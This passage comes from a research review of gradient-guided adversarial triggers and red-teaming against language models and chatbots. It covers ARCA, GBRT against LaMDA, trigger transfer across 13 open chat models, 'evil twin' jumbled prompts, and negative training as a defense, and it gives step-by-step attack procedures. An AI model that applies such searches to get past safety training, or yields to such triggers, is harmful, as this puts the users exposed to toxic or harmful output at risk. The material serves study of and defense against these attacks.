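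Jones and colleagues added a similar fluency term to ARCA, the average log-probability of the prompt tokens after the first. They also gave some prompts fixed openings, such as "She said", which guarantee that part of the prompt is readable and let the auditor choose a subject, but the tokens that follow can still be odd. They used these constraints to collect examples and published a selection. Their success rates come from searches without the constraints, so it is unknown how much requiring readable prompts lowers ARCA's success rate.

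### Filtering by part of speech

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, a student-style project paper, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) combined a perplexity term with a grammatical filter to attack a film-review classifier with three-word triggers. The universal search proposed 100 candidates for each position, and the filter kept only words that fit common part-of-speech patterns, such as adverb-adjective-noun. Beam search then kept the five best partial triggers, because always taking the single best word produced nonsense again.

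The perplexity term is weak because it multiplies GPT-2's raw perplexity by 0.00005. Reducing a trigger's perplexity from 1,000 to 100 lowers the term by only 0.045, while the classifier's loss ranges from 0 to 5. The term rules out extreme jumbles, but the filter is probably mainly responsible for excluding milder ones.

The constrained triggers reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 4%, and on negative ones from 89% to 12%. The unconstrained search reached 9% on both. Requiring readable triggers therefore seems to have barely weakened the attack, but many of the triggers are strong opinions, like "utterly worthless rubbish". Putting such a phrase before a favorable review changes what the text says, so it isn't strange for a classifier to predict "negative". Random candidates also reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 9% with the same filter, perplexity term and beam search,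 so the gradient wasn't essential.

The team also retrained the classifier on reviews with triggers attached, generating new triggers after each of 100 rounds. Accuracy under attack on negative reviews rose from 3% to only 49% in the results table, though the abstract gives 12% to 48%.

### Searching among phrases that a generator can write

A fluency term penalizes nonsense after the search has produced it. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) instead searches the outputs of a text generator, which turns a list of random numbers, called a noise vector, into a short phrase. The generator was trained on a large collection of English sentences, so most noise vectors produce something close to English.

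The attack works as follows:

1. Draw a random noise vector and generate a phrase from it.
2. Put the phrase in front of a batch of texts and compute the classifier's loss.
3. Use the gradient to move the noise vector in the direction that increases the loss.
4. If the vector has moved too far from its starting point, pull it back to the allowed distance.
5. Repeat for 1,000 steps, and run the whole procedure from 256 starting points.
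6. Rank the resulting phrases by the classifier's accuracy plus 0.05 times their average GPT-2 loss per token, and keep the one with the lowest total.

This avoids the rounding problem that made He and Glass's continuous search fail, because a point between two noise vectors still produces a phrase. Step 4 is necessary because vectors far from those used to train the generator can produce bad text.

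Eight-word triggers cut accuracy on positive film reviews from 89% to 27%, while Wallace's search with the same vocabulary cut it to 16%. On negative reviews, accuracy fell from 83% to 9%, compared with 3% for Wallace's search. Both searches excluded a list of sentiment words, so these results are more informative than results from triggers that state an opinion. The triggers can still carry some sentiment, though, since one used against positive reviews describes an accident.

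Human raters compared the triggers in pairs and judged Song's more natural 78% of the time and Wallace's 11%. When shown one text at a time, they rated 44% of texts with Song's triggers as natural, compared with 23% of texts with Wallace's and 83% of unaltered texts. Song's phrases were therefore easier to miss, but still far from ordinary writing. Song and colleagues tested only classifiers and didn't try to make a model write toxic text.

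### Building a whole message around one token

A chatbot can also write most of its attacker's message. Mehrabi and colleagues used this method to attack DialoGPT, a chatbot Microsoft built on GPT-2. DialoGPT wrote both sides of 100 ten-turn conversations, half on neutral topics and half on more sensitive ones from Reddit. On the third turn, the attacker's side sent a message designed to provoke a toxic reply.

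The team compared three attacks. The first was Wallace's universal search with a six-token trigger, and the second added a language-model term to that search. The third searched for single-token triggers. The attacker's copy of DialoGPT received one of these tokens along with the conversation so far and wrote ten candidate messages, from which the attacker chose one. The message usually fit the topic because DialoGPT wrote it in response to the conversation.

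The language-model term lowered the average perplexity of the messages from about 10 million to 10,000, and building them around one token lowered it to 160, compared with 39 for ordinary conversation. A model that assigned equal probability to all of GPT-2's tokens would have a perplexity of 50,257 on any text, so the language-model term removed the most improbable text, but the messages were still far from English. A few extreme triggers may dominate these averages.

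Crowd workers gave the single-token method the best scores for fluency, relevance and coherence. They judged about 20% of replies toxic for each of the three attacks, so readability did not measurably reduce the attack's success. It had greatly reduced success for He and Glass, but their search had to produce one exact reply, while any toxic reply counted here.

The single-token attack worked best when the attacker sent the most toxic of the ten candidates. Those messages averaged 0.61 on Perspective API's toxicity score, and the replies averaged 0.21. When the attacker sent the least toxic candidate, the averages were 0.10 and 0.11. Mehrabi and colleagues call their attacks imperceptible because the messages are fluent and fit the conversation. But a human moderator would notice many of the messages sent under the first rule, because their average score is above the 0.5 at which the paper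 counts a text as toxic.

It is also unclear how much the gradient search contributed, because every attack in the comparison used a token the search had found. Having DialoGPT write ten messages without such a token and sending the most toxic one might have worked almost as well. Team members who attacked the chatbot by hand got toxic replies in 10% of cases, which they considered in line with the automatic attacks.

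### Masking the words behind a toxic reply

The second half of the same paper proposes a defense that changes the chatbot's input and leaves its weights alone. It uses Toxic-bert, a classifier from the Detoxify project, and two tools that estimate how much each word contributed to a result:

1. Generate a reply and run Toxic-bert on it. If the reply isn't toxic, send it.
2. Find the word in the reply that contributed most to the toxicity score.
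3. Find the word in the user's message that contributed most to that word of the reply.
4. Mask the word in the user's message, generate a new reply and return to the check.

Suppose "turnip" were a serious insult. A user writes "my boss is a turnip, right?" and the chatbot drafts "yes, a total turnip". The defense traces the insult back to "turnip" in the message and hides it. The chatbot then responds to "my boss is a ___, right?" and might say "i hope you get along", which stays on topic but is written without the most important word in the message.

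The defense removed all the toxic replies according to Toxic-bert, but this is weak evidence because the defense only sends replies that Toxic-bert has passed. The number of words it had to mask is more informative. Masking one word was enough in every case except about a tenth of those involving the triggers with a language-model term, which needed up to three.

Masking the attacker's trigger did worse, even though it relied on knowing which tokens formed the trigger, which a real defender wouldn't know. It removed 71% of the toxic replies to the plain six-token triggers and 75% of those to the strongest single-token attack. Other words in the message were sometimes more toxic than the trigger and provoked the toxic reply on their own. These percentages probably come from a small number of conversations.

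A simpler defense, which changed the subject whenever a reply was toxic, also passed Toxic-bert every time. Raters scored it poorly for relevance and preferred the masking defense, although they saw only 27 conversations for each.

Tests with other inputs and classifiers give a better idea of how much masking helps. On attacks that team members wrote by hand, one round of masking removed 70% of the toxic replies. The team also applied one round to GPT-2 with 100,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset for testing toxic output. Toxic outputs fell by 81% according to Toxic-bert, the classifier used inside the defense, but by only 31% according to Perspective API and 23% according to a third classifier. Much of the apparent improvement was therefore specific to Toxic-bert. Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that masking could also fail when no single word makes a sentence toxic.

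Knowing which words in a prompt cause toxic output can also help an attacker. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) identifies these words, then builds new prompts from five of them chosen at random. These prompts led to toxic output 3.0% of the time, compared with 0.6% for ordinary RealToxicityPrompts prompts and 2.3% for random words from the most provocative prompts. With 100 samples per method, the difference between 3.0% and 2.3% could easily be chance.

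### Following the gradient through the reply

Mehrabi's attacks still depend on finding tokens that make prewritten toxic text probable. Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024), in *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, dropped the prewritten text and optimized a classifier's score of the reply instead. Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail.

Their method, GBRT, learns token probabilities for six prompt positions and, like GBDA, uses the Gumbel-softmax to draw a blend of tokens at each one. It draws the reply tokens as blends too, so the gradient can pass from the safety classifier back through four reply tokens and the model to the prompt. Afterwards, the team takes the most probable token in each prompt position and tests the resulting prompt with greedy decoding.

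The target was a version of LaMDA, Google's dialogue model, with 2 billion weights. It also served as the classifier during the search, and a separate classifier with 8 billion weights scored the results. With basic GBRT, 71% of prompts succeeded according to the first classifier and 33% according to the second. The second classifier's rate fell to 12% when it received only the reply. The search had often found toxic prompts that raised the score even though the reply was harmless. Hiding the prompt from the classifier during the search increased the reply-only rate to 57%.

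Two other versions were designed to produce readable prompts. One added a "realism loss", which penalizes tokens to which a language model assigns low probability. The other used the same gradient to fine-tune a language model to write the prompts. The team compared both with an earlier method that uses reinforcement learning to train a prompt-writing model, rewarding it whenever its prompt leads to an unsafe reply.

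| Method | Typical prompt perplexity | Coherence (1–5) | Prompt toxicity (1–5) | Unique prompts with unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic GBRT | 72,000 | 1.73 | 3.16 | 12% |
| GBRT, prompt hidden from classifier | 79,000 | 1.35 | 1.85 | 57% |
| GBRT with realism loss | 2,800 | 2.29 | 4.13 | 62% |
| GBRT with fine-tuned prompt writer | 1,000 | 2.89 | 4.54 | 19% |
| Reinforcement learning | 120 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 12% |

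The perplexities here are converted from the average log-perplexity. Two co-authors rated coherence and toxicity on 50 prompts per method. The last column comes from the separate classifier, which was given only the reply.

The realism loss made prompts more readable and five times as successful. Wichers and colleagues attribute the higher success rate to greater variety, since repeated prompts count only once. The prompts also became more toxic, as Mehrabi's team had found when they added a language-model term to the universal search. This is probably because hostile language is both fluent and provocative, so when the search can no longer use jumbled text, it finds insults instead. A chatbot that answers abuse with abuse is still failing, but this problem is more familiar than a chatbot insulting a polite user.

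Reinforcement learning produced the only fully coherent prompts, and none of them were toxic, but it often repeated itself. Doubling the sample from 200 prompts to 400 raised the number of different successful prompts only from 22 to 24.

The gradient methods also exploited a weakness in the classifier, which was trained mostly on English. With the realism loss, half the prompts were in German, where the classifier was probably more likely to label a harmless reply unsafe. Removing German tokens from the vocabulary raised the success rate from 44% to 62%.

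On a version of LaMDA that the team had fine-tuned for safety, 20% of the prompts from basic GBRT still produced unsafe replies, while none of those from reinforcement learning did. The team didn't test the two versions of GBRT that write more readable prompts on this model, so the result shows only that unreadable prompts could get past the fine-tuning.

They also fine-tuned the original model to avoid unsafe replies to 224 successful prompts and attacked it again. The attack success rate fell from 12% to 2% for basic GBRT and from 57% to 10% for the version with the hidden prompt. The 224 prompts came from these two methods, whose prompts were the least readable in the table, so the test measures protection against more prompts of the same kind.

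### Letting a language model write the prompts

Some recent work still combines a search guided by the attack loss with a source of fluent text. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026), for example, takes its candidate tokens from a language model that fills in several blanks at once.

Other researchers optimize a model that writes prompts instead of optimizing the prompt itself. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) trains such a model to elicit toxic replies and requires its prompts to look natural. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, train one on pairs of better and worse prompts, where a better prompt is effective and probable. They report 5.1 times the success rate on a Llama model, with prompts 2.1 times as likely to occur. One setting balances success against perplexity, much as λ does in He and Glass's loss.

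A language model that writes prompts produces fluent text from the start, so it doesn't have to search for the rare readable sequences among jumbled ones. But it tends to stay close to what it would normally write. Jones and colleagues argue that direct optimization takes far less computation and is better at finding rare, specific failures.

*The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), Amazon's technical report, describes a method that generates prompts with a language model instead of a gradient search over tokens. Human testers collect prompts that might cause a violation, the language model writes variations on them, and the variations that succeed become examples for the next round. Amazon adapted this procedure from FLIRT, which Mehrabi and others published a year after the DialoGPT attacks. The prompts can be in several languages and extend over several turns, but the search starts from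 problems people have already thought of.

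## Whether triggers work on other models, and why nonsense works at all

A trigger transfers if it also succeeds on a model that wasn't used in the search for it. Users of a commercial chatbot could then attack it with a trigger that someone optimized on an open model, even though they can't run a gradient-guided search on the chatbot itself. Transfer is also a clue to why jumbled text works at all. A string that works on many models must depend on something they share, such as the text they learned from, while one that works on a single model may depend on an accident of that model's training.

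### Transfer between plain language models

Wallace and colleagues developed their trigger on the version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights, then tried it on the next larger version, which has 345 million. The larger model produced explicitly racist text 58% of the time, compared with 63% for the smaller one, and its output was more fluent. If both figures come from about 100 samples, the difference could easily be chance. However, this was a fairly easy test because the two versions share a vocabulary and were trained on the same collection of web pages, and any racist text counted as a success.

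Jones and colleagues tested transfer across a larger gap, from GPT-2 to GPT-3. They took 100 three-token prompts for which ARCA, their joint search over prompt and output, had found a two-token toxic completion in GPT-2. When they gave these prompts to GPT-3, only 4% produced the identical output, but 50% produced the same first token, and the team judged 21% of the outputs toxic. At least 17 of the 21 toxic outputs therefore differed from the one the search had targeted, so toxicity transferred more often than the exact wording.

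The 21% figure is hard to judge because Jones and colleagues don't report how often GPT-3 gives toxic completions to other odd three-token prompts. Some of the agreement on the first token probably comes from common English phrases. Any competent model is likely to follow "guinea" with "pig", and a pair like that transfers without revealing a failure in either model.

### Chat models and the searches of 2023

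Chat models are harder to attack, partly because the attacker doesn't control the text just before the reply. The chat software inserts a marker there to open the chatbot's turn, which separates the adversarial tokens from the reply. To test attacks under this constraint, Carlini and colleagues took harmless conversations from a public dataset, used the search to choose 30 tokens in the user's message, and targeted toxic phrases of one to three tokens from Jones's list. They counted an attack as successful if the phrase appeared anywhere in the reply.

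They tested GPT-2, a chat version of Meta's LLaMA model with no explicit safety training, and Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to avoid toxic output. The table gives the success rates for ARCA and for GBDA, the search that optimizes token probabilities.

| Model | ARCA, tokens before the question | ARCA, tokens after the question | GBDA, tokens before | GBDA, tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
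| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

A low success rate can come from a weak search as well as from a safe model. Nobody had trained LLaMA to avoid toxic text, yet ARCA's success rate on it fell from 61% to 2% when the adversarial tokens came before the question, a little further from the reply. Vicuna's lower rate of 8% looks like the effect of safety training, but it could also reflect a weak search.

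Vicuna's failure count also includes some milder cases. In one, the model swore at the user as instructed and then explained that it was joking. Carlini and colleagues found fewer than ten of these.

### Checking the search by brute force

To find out whether the models were robust or the searches were weak, Carlini and colleagues built test problems that they knew had solutions. They worked backwards:

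1. Take a short piece of text from Wikipedia, which will stay fixed.
2. Put every possible short token sequence in front of it, or a million random ones if there are too many, and record what GPT-2 produces each time.
3. Pick an output that appears for only about one sequence in a million.
4. Give the search the fixed text and this output, and see whether it can find any sequence that works.

Their example of a fixed text is "Barack", which GPT-2 almost always continues with "Obama". If "The first name [" comes before it, the model is likely to produce a closing bracket instead. An attacker who has to elicit the bracket therefore knows that at least one prefix works.

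ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA 3.1%. When Carlini's team made the task easier by allowing ten times as many tokens as the known solution needed, ARCA still solved only 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%.

ARCA was still much better than guessing. With the settings Jones and colleagues used, it would test at most 10 × 32 × 50 = 16,000 inputs for a ten-token problem, a tiny fraction of those possible. The same number of random guesses would solve about 1.6% of problems in which one sequence in a million works.

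The target outputs in this check were harmless, and all the problems used GPT-2 because brute force takes too much computation on larger models. Carlini and colleagues argue that a search that fails on GPT-2 is unlikely to do better on a model that resists it more. The check therefore shows that ARCA's 8% success rate wasn't evidence that Vicuna had no toxic replies left to find, though it doesn't show that Vicuna had any.

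Their experiments with pictures gave a more direct reason to doubt Vicuna's safety. Some models that accept both pictures and text convert the picture into vectors like those that represent tokens, then use Vicuna to write the reply. The team got toxic output in every attempt by altering the picture. The language model could therefore produce such output given the right vectors, although a picture can supply vectors that match no token. The team conjectured that a better text search would also succeed, and stronger searches later did so against safety-trained chat models, including Vicuna.

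### Transfer among 13 open chat models

The stronger searches led people to believe that their triggers would work on almost any chat model. Meade, Patel and Reddy tested this on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024). They used GCG to optimize triggers that make chat models answer harmful requests, then tried the triggers on models not used in the search. They measured how much each trigger raised the rate of harmful answers, as judged by a classifier, so that a model which already complied without a trigger would not count as a success.

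Some triggers worked on some other models, but success on one model poorly predicted success on another, even between two sizes of the same chat model.

The models' vulnerability also varied greatly with their safety training. Some had gone through preference optimization, which uses comparisons between better and worse replies to make bad replies less likely and good ones more likely. Others had only learned to imitate good replies, including refusals. Triggers rarely transferred to the preference-optimized models, and searches run directly on those models often failed. The models trained only by imitation were much easier to attack, and triggers found on them also tended to work for new kinds of request, including requests for hate speech.

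This was hard to predict from ordinary safety tests. The first version of the paper reports how often each model gave harmful answers without a trigger, averaged over five sets of harmful requests. The rates were 0% and 1.0% for two models trained with preference optimization. Among the models trained by imitation, the rates were 12.0% for Vicuna and 20.4% for another model, but only 0.2%, 2.1% and 4.8% for three others.

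Meade and colleagues made the model that scored 0.2% by training the base version of Llama 2 on conversations with replies from its chat version. The resulting model refused almost as reliably as the chat version but was much more vulnerable to triggers. This is the best evidence that the type of training matters, because the two models started from the same weights and give similar replies to ordinary requests. The team also trained the models that scored 2.1% and 4.8% from the same base version, but on other data. Most of the remaining models came from other developers and differ in many other ways. The 0.2% model and the chat version may still differ in the amount of safety training as well as the type.

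The brute-force check showed that a search can miss triggers that exist. This is also true of GCG, though it is stronger than ARCA on this kind of task. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours, and they do not claim that transferable triggers are impossible for the more robust models. A trigger that fails on the model it was optimized for provides little evidence about transfer, since there was no success to carry over.

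*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* identifies three statistical properties that correlate strongly with whether a trigger works on requests and models that were not used to find it.

### Two explanations and what they predict

One explanation for why triggers work is that they activate associations the model learned from its training data. A trigger might, for example, contain words that often appear near racist text, with the grammar removed. Models trained on similar text should have similar associations, so the trigger should transfer between them even if their designs differ. The tokens that contribute most to the trigger's effect should be related to the output, and ordinary sentences containing the same words should have some of the same effect. It should also be hard to find triggers that produce text unlike anything in the training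 data.

The other explanation is that a trigger exploits quirks of a single model. Training starts from random weights and doesn't determine how a model responds to most jumbled inputs, so each model could respond in its own arbitrary way. In that case, a trigger should fail on a second model, even one with the same design and training data, and its tokens need not be related to the output.

A trigger can combine the two, because the search keeps any token that lowers the loss on the model it runs on. Safety training makes it even harder to predict whether a trigger will work on another model. Two models may have learned the same associations from the web, but if developers have trained one of them not to express those associations, a trigger that relies on them may work only on the other.

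### Associations in the training data

The clearest case of a learned association comes from Wallace and colleagues' attack on models that classify whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. When they added the word "nobody" to the start of the second sentence, one model labeled it a contradiction in 99.43% of the pairs where the original sentence followed from the first.

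The team traced this to the dataset. They ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word appears with a label than it would by chance. "Nobody" had the highest score for contradictions. A model trained on this dataset can often predict the correct label from the word, without comparing the two sentences.

The same ranking can supply triggers without any gradient. Adding "no" reduced one model's accuracy to 2.26% on pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, and adding "tv", which has no obvious negative meaning, reduced it to 1.45%. Triggers also transferred nearly perfectly between models. Wallace and colleagues searched using only two models, but "nobody" reduced a third model's accuracy on these pairs from 90.88% to 0.50%. The first explanation predicts this transfer because all three models were trained on the same dataset.

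The results for reading comprehension were more mixed. The trigger for "why" questions contained "because", the word most strongly associated with the text just before the answer to such questions, but other trigger tokens had weak associations or none. When the team built triggers by randomly combining strongly associated words, the best of 20 did only slightly better than the target answer alone.

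The models evidently relied on finding an answer of the right type, and the triggers supplied one. This cruder shortcut explained more of the triggers' success. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?", the triggers succeeded every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96% of the time for "why".

Wallace's team did not do this kind of analysis for the GPT-2 trigger, and GPT-2's web training text has no labels to count, so the evidence about generated text is less direct. The "kill you" example from He and Glass, a threat recombined from technical and joking uses of "kill", fits the first explanation. Their search's failure to produce random strings of common words fits it too, because arbitrary quirks should have made some of these strings as easy to reach as an insult. However, the search missed many reachable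 replies, so it might have missed some of these strings as well.

In Heidenreich and Williams's experiments, GPT-2's texts about vaccines and climate change leaned the same way whichever side the target statements took. Plausibly, the trigger raises a subject and GPT-2 supplies the view that its training text most often expressed in that context. If so, the same trigger could make a model trained on different text write about the same subject but take the opposite stance.

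On this reading, the racist trigger's mention of a racial group would set the subject. The group's name alone rarely produced explicitly racist text, so the other tokens must set the tone, but nobody has shown which associations are involved.

### Signs of quirks

A reading-comprehension trigger can also fit one model too closely and work less well on others. The trigger for "who" questions succeeded 48.3% of the time on the model that Wallace and colleagues attacked, but 21.9%, 4.2% and 15.4% of the time on three models with other designs. They then trained a second copy of the first model on the same data, changing only the random starting weights, and searched for a trigger that worked on both copies. The new trigger succeeded less often on the first model, at 34.4%, but more often on the other three, at 28.9%, 7.3% and 33.5%.

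The two copies had the same design and the same data, so anything that worked on only one was a quirk of that copy. Searching over both favors triggers that rely less on such quirks, so the gain in transfer suggests that quirks had contributed to the first trigger's success. Transfer did not improve for "why" questions, however.

Deleting tokens also showed that some of them helped only on the model for which the search had chosen them. Removing any single token from these triggers always made them less successful on that model. But removing the word "known" and some punctuation from the "why" trigger raised its success rate on one of the other models from 49.7% to 72.9%. Wallace and colleagues picked these deletions by testing them on the second model, so selection inflates the 72.9% somewhat.

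### Nonsense that asks for ordinary text

More recent research looks at jumbled prompts that lead to harmless text, where it is easier to compare a jumble with a normal request. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for jumbles that make a model behave as it would after a given readable prompt. They had Vicuna write 100 replies to the original prompt, then used GCG to find a new prompt that made those replies as probable as possible. They measured the difference between the two prompts as

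difference = average over replies of [log P(reply | original prompt) − log P(reply | new prompt)]

The replies come from the original prompt. The difference is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions, and it is zero if both prompts give every reply the same probability.

For the prompt "Describe the star formation process", the best jumble had a difference of 4.4. GPT-4, which had seen the same 100 replies, guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a difference of 16.3. A typical reply was about 80 times less probable after the jumble than after the original prompt, and about 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's guess. Across 100 prompts, the jumbles beat GPT-4's guesses 92% of the time when the search started from those guesses, but only 54% of the time when it started from arbitrary tokens.

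The jumbles transferred surprisingly well. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 of them to 14 models, including Vicuna itself, and had GPT-4 rate whether each reply answered the original prompt. The share of replies that got the top rating was 71% on Vicuna, 75% on Google's Gemini Pro, 62% on GPT-4 and 36% on Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. It was above 50% on every model except Haiku.

Much of this success may come from readable fragments. The jumble about stars contains "stars" and a misspelled "effect", and one about gardening contains "aerate soil". These searches started from GPT-4's guesses in ordinary English, so the fragments may be left over from them. A person could probably work out some of the requests from the same clues. Giving the models only the readable words would show how much the rest of the jumble contributes.

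The fragments also suggest why these prompts transferred better than the triggers in Meade's study. A request about soil only has to convey its subject, and every model has learned about soil. A trigger for a harmful request also has to overcome a refusal, which depends on how each developer trained the model. The two studies also measured success differently, which may matter too.

Another of Melamed's experiments started from arbitrary tokens, which avoided the problem of leftover English. It used seven sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text in the same order. Jumbles optimized on the larger models worked very well on the smaller ones, but those optimized on the smaller models worked less well on the larger ones, so shared training data was not enough for equally good transfer in both directions. GPT-2's racist trigger did work on a larger model, but that test counted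 any racist text as a success, while Melamed's measured how closely the jumble reproduced the behavior of a particular prompt.

Made-up words can also carry meaning through their spelling. Melamed and colleagues cite a nonsense phrase that led DALL-E 2, an image generator, to draw birds. Another researcher noticed that the phrase resembled Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two bird families. A string that looks like a private code may be a distorted version of text the model has seen.

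### What the tokens in a jumble do

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) used a version of GCG to find jumbled ten-token prompts that made Pythia produce an exact continuation, typically about eight tokens long, under greedy decoding. They then deleted, replaced and reordered the tokens in 208 successful prompts.

In 73% of the prompts, the team could delete at least one token without changing the continuation, and from those prompts it removed an average of 2.6 of the ten tokens. Digits, punctuation and bits of code made up 47% of the deleted tokens but only 24% of the tokens that remained. The search has to fill a fixed number of positions, so it probably leaves junk in positions that don't affect the continuation.

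The last token of a jumble mattered most, since the team could almost never delete or replace it without ruining the continuation. It usually led naturally into the output, forming a pair with the output's first token that was about as common as pairs in normal text. Most pairs of neighboring tokens inside the jumble, by contrast, never occur in Pythia's training data.

The remaining tokens ranged from fillers to keywords. Many tokens could replace a filler, as long as some token occupied its position. Keywords had few substitutes, and those were usually related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". In one prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the continuation from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. The model evidently used the word's meaning, even though the rest of the prompt made no sense.

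The general pattern is less clear-cut than that example. When Rakotonirina and colleagues replaced a token and exactly one word of the continuation changed, the replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one in 59% of cases, compared with 48% for the original token. Token order also mattered, because the model almost always failed to produce the same continuation when the tokens were shuffled, even if the last one stayed in place.

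Normal text behaved similarly. The team could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in Wikipedia passages without changing what Pythia wrote next, and the last token was again the hardest to change. They conclude that machine-found prompts work through the same mechanisms as ordinary language. The search finds inputs that keep the parts Pythia uses but lack the grammar that would make them readable.

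Melamed and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they replaced single tokens with a placeholder for unknown text, jumbled prompts lost more of their effect than normal prompts did, and few tokens were dispensable. Part of the disagreement comes from the test. Rakotonirina's team tried 10,000 replacements, while a placeholder is only one and may be disruptive. Jumbled prompts may also contain less repetition than sentences, so losing any useful token does more damage.

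Other results that Rakotonirina and colleagues cite are mixed. In 2023, some of the same researchers found that the prompts that transferred best contained more English words and depended less on word order than those that didn't transfer, as the first explanation predicts. Another study from that year found that jumbles and normal text often follow different pathways through a model's layers. A model can therefore produce the same words in response to a jumble and a sentence while processing them differently.

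These experiments used targets that the models could easily have written anyway, and the largest model Rakotonirina's team tested had 12 billion weights. A trigger for a chatbot that refuses toxic requests may need different kinds of tokens. Only one of the six models had been trained to follow instructions, and its jumbles were the hardest to shorten. The team could delete tokens from 27% of them, compared with at least 60% for every other model.

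*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) uses jumbles as training data. The researchers took a small, high-quality set of instructions and replies, replaced the instructions with machine-found jumbled equivalents, and fine-tuned three models on the result. These models won 47% to 52% of direct comparisons with models fine-tuned on the readable originals. The paper reports that models handle such text by filtering out irrelevant tokens and working out a meaning from the rest. The training result is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because the replies were still in normal language, and a model can learn a good deal about answering well from them alone.

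## Training a chatbot on the inputs the search finds

He and Glass had blamed insults on training that teaches a model what to say but never what to avoid. In 2019 they proposed negative training, which fine-tunes the model on the inputs that gibbs-enum finds so that it gives the bad replies to them a lower probability. They compare this to parents who show a child how to use "hate" and also explain that it is impolite to tell someone "I hate you".

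### From expected risk to a training rule

The derivation starts with the expected risk, which here is the chance that the model gives a bad reply. Let c(x, y) be 1 if y is a bad reply to the input x, and 0 otherwise. Then

expected risk = average over inputs x of [sum over replies y of P(y | x) × c(x, y)]

Lowering the risk requires its gradient with respect to the model's weights, but nobody can add up every possible reply. He and Glass use a standard step from reinforcement learning, the log-derivative trick. The gradient of log P is the gradient of P divided by P, so

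gradient of P = P × gradient of log P

Substituting this into the sum turns it into an average over replies that the model itself produces:

gradient of risk = average over inputs x and sampled replies y of [c(x, y) × gradient of log P(y | x)]

The method samples replies and, for each bad one, adjusts the weights to lower its log-probability. This is the ordinary training update with the sign reversed, since ordinary training raises the log-probability of real replies.

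For insults, the method departs from the derivation. Sampling would almost never produce one of the listed sentences, even after an input that counts as a hit, so He and Glass take each insult from the list, search for an input that makes it probable, and lower its log-probability at full strength. The expected risk would weight the same pair by its tiny probability, so the pair would contribute almost nothing. The derivation also treats c as fixed, although whether a pair counts as a hit depends on the model's current probabilities. In practice, the method reduces the worst case that the search can find for each insult, rather than the average rate of insults.

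### The training loop

The full loss has a second term that keeps the model's ordinary conversation intact:

combined loss = negative loss + λ × ordinary loss

The ordinary loss is the negative log-likelihood of real replies. He and Glass set λ to 0.1 for Ubuntu and 1 for Switchboard and OpenSubtitles. Training then works as follows:

1. Take a target from a list of 500 malicious sentences and run gibbs-enum to find an input for it.
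2. If the pair is not a hit, move on to the next target.
3. If it is a hit, adjust the weights to lower the log-probability of the target after that input.
4. Draw a real message and reply from the training data, and raise the log-probability of the reply, with the step scaled by λ.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the pair is no longer a hit.
6. At the end of the list, start again with a new search for every target, for 20 passes in total.

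The code processes targets in batches of 100. Searching again on each pass matters because a model could learn to handle one fixed set of inputs and remain vulnerable to all the others.

This much searching takes a lot of computation, so He and Glass used a weaker version of gibbs-enum than in 2018, with 5 sweeps instead of 50 and 5 random starts instead of 10. For a 15-word input, this lowers the maximum from 750,000 runs of the model per target to 37,500. Twenty passes over 500 targets could still take 375 million runs.

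Later research on unlearning, which tries to remove specific material from a trained model, shows why steps 4 and 5 are needed. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) tested training that only lowers the probability of unwanted text. The model's usefulness quickly dropped to zero, and it began to write gibberish. A log-probability has no lower limit, so lowering it further always reduces the loss. Negative training stops lowering a pair's probability once the pair is no longer a hit, and training on the ordinary replies moves the model back towards normal conversation.

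Under the stopping rule, a target can also stop being a hit while keeping much of its probability. Suppose again that "turnip" is a serious insult, and that after some input the tokens of "you are a turnip" and the end marker have log-probabilities of −1, −1.5, −2, −3.8 and −1. This is a hit under the minimum criterion because all five are above −4.08, the threshold for the Ubuntu model in this experiment. If training lowers "a" to −2.4 and "turnip" to −4.3, the pair is no longer a hit because "turnip" is below the threshold. The total log-probability falls only from −9.3 to −10.2, so the insult is still about 40% as probable as it was. Repeated passes may lower it further, but a hit rate of zero doesn't imply that they have.

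### Results on trained and unseen targets

To test whether the effect extended beyond the training list, He and Glass wrote a second list of 500 malicious sentences, none identical to a training target. They also tried enlarging the training list with a paraphrasing model. One paraphrase per target brought the list to 1,000 sentences, and four brought it to 2,500.

The table gives the share of targets for which gibbs-enum found a hit, along with the model's perplexity on ordinary test conversations. Ubuntu and OpenSubtitles use the minimum criterion. Switchboard uses the average criterion because the search found very few minimum hits there.

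| Training data | Targets trained on | Any input: trained / unseen | Perplexity | Plausible input: trained / unseen | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | none | 16.4% / 12.6% | 59.5 | 7.8% / 5.2% | 59.5 |
| Ubuntu | 500 | 0% / 2% | 60.4 | 0.2% / 1.4% | 60.0 |
| Ubuntu | 1,000 | 0.1% / 1.4% | 60.7 | 0.1% / 1% | 60.2 |
| Ubuntu | 2,500 | 0.04% / 0% | 62.1 | 0.2% / 0% | 63.4 |
| Switchboard | none | 27.8% / 27.6% | 42.8 | 19.6% / 21% | 42.8 |
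| Switchboard | 500 | 3.8% / 13.4% | 42.9 | 2.2% / 9.4% | 42.7 |
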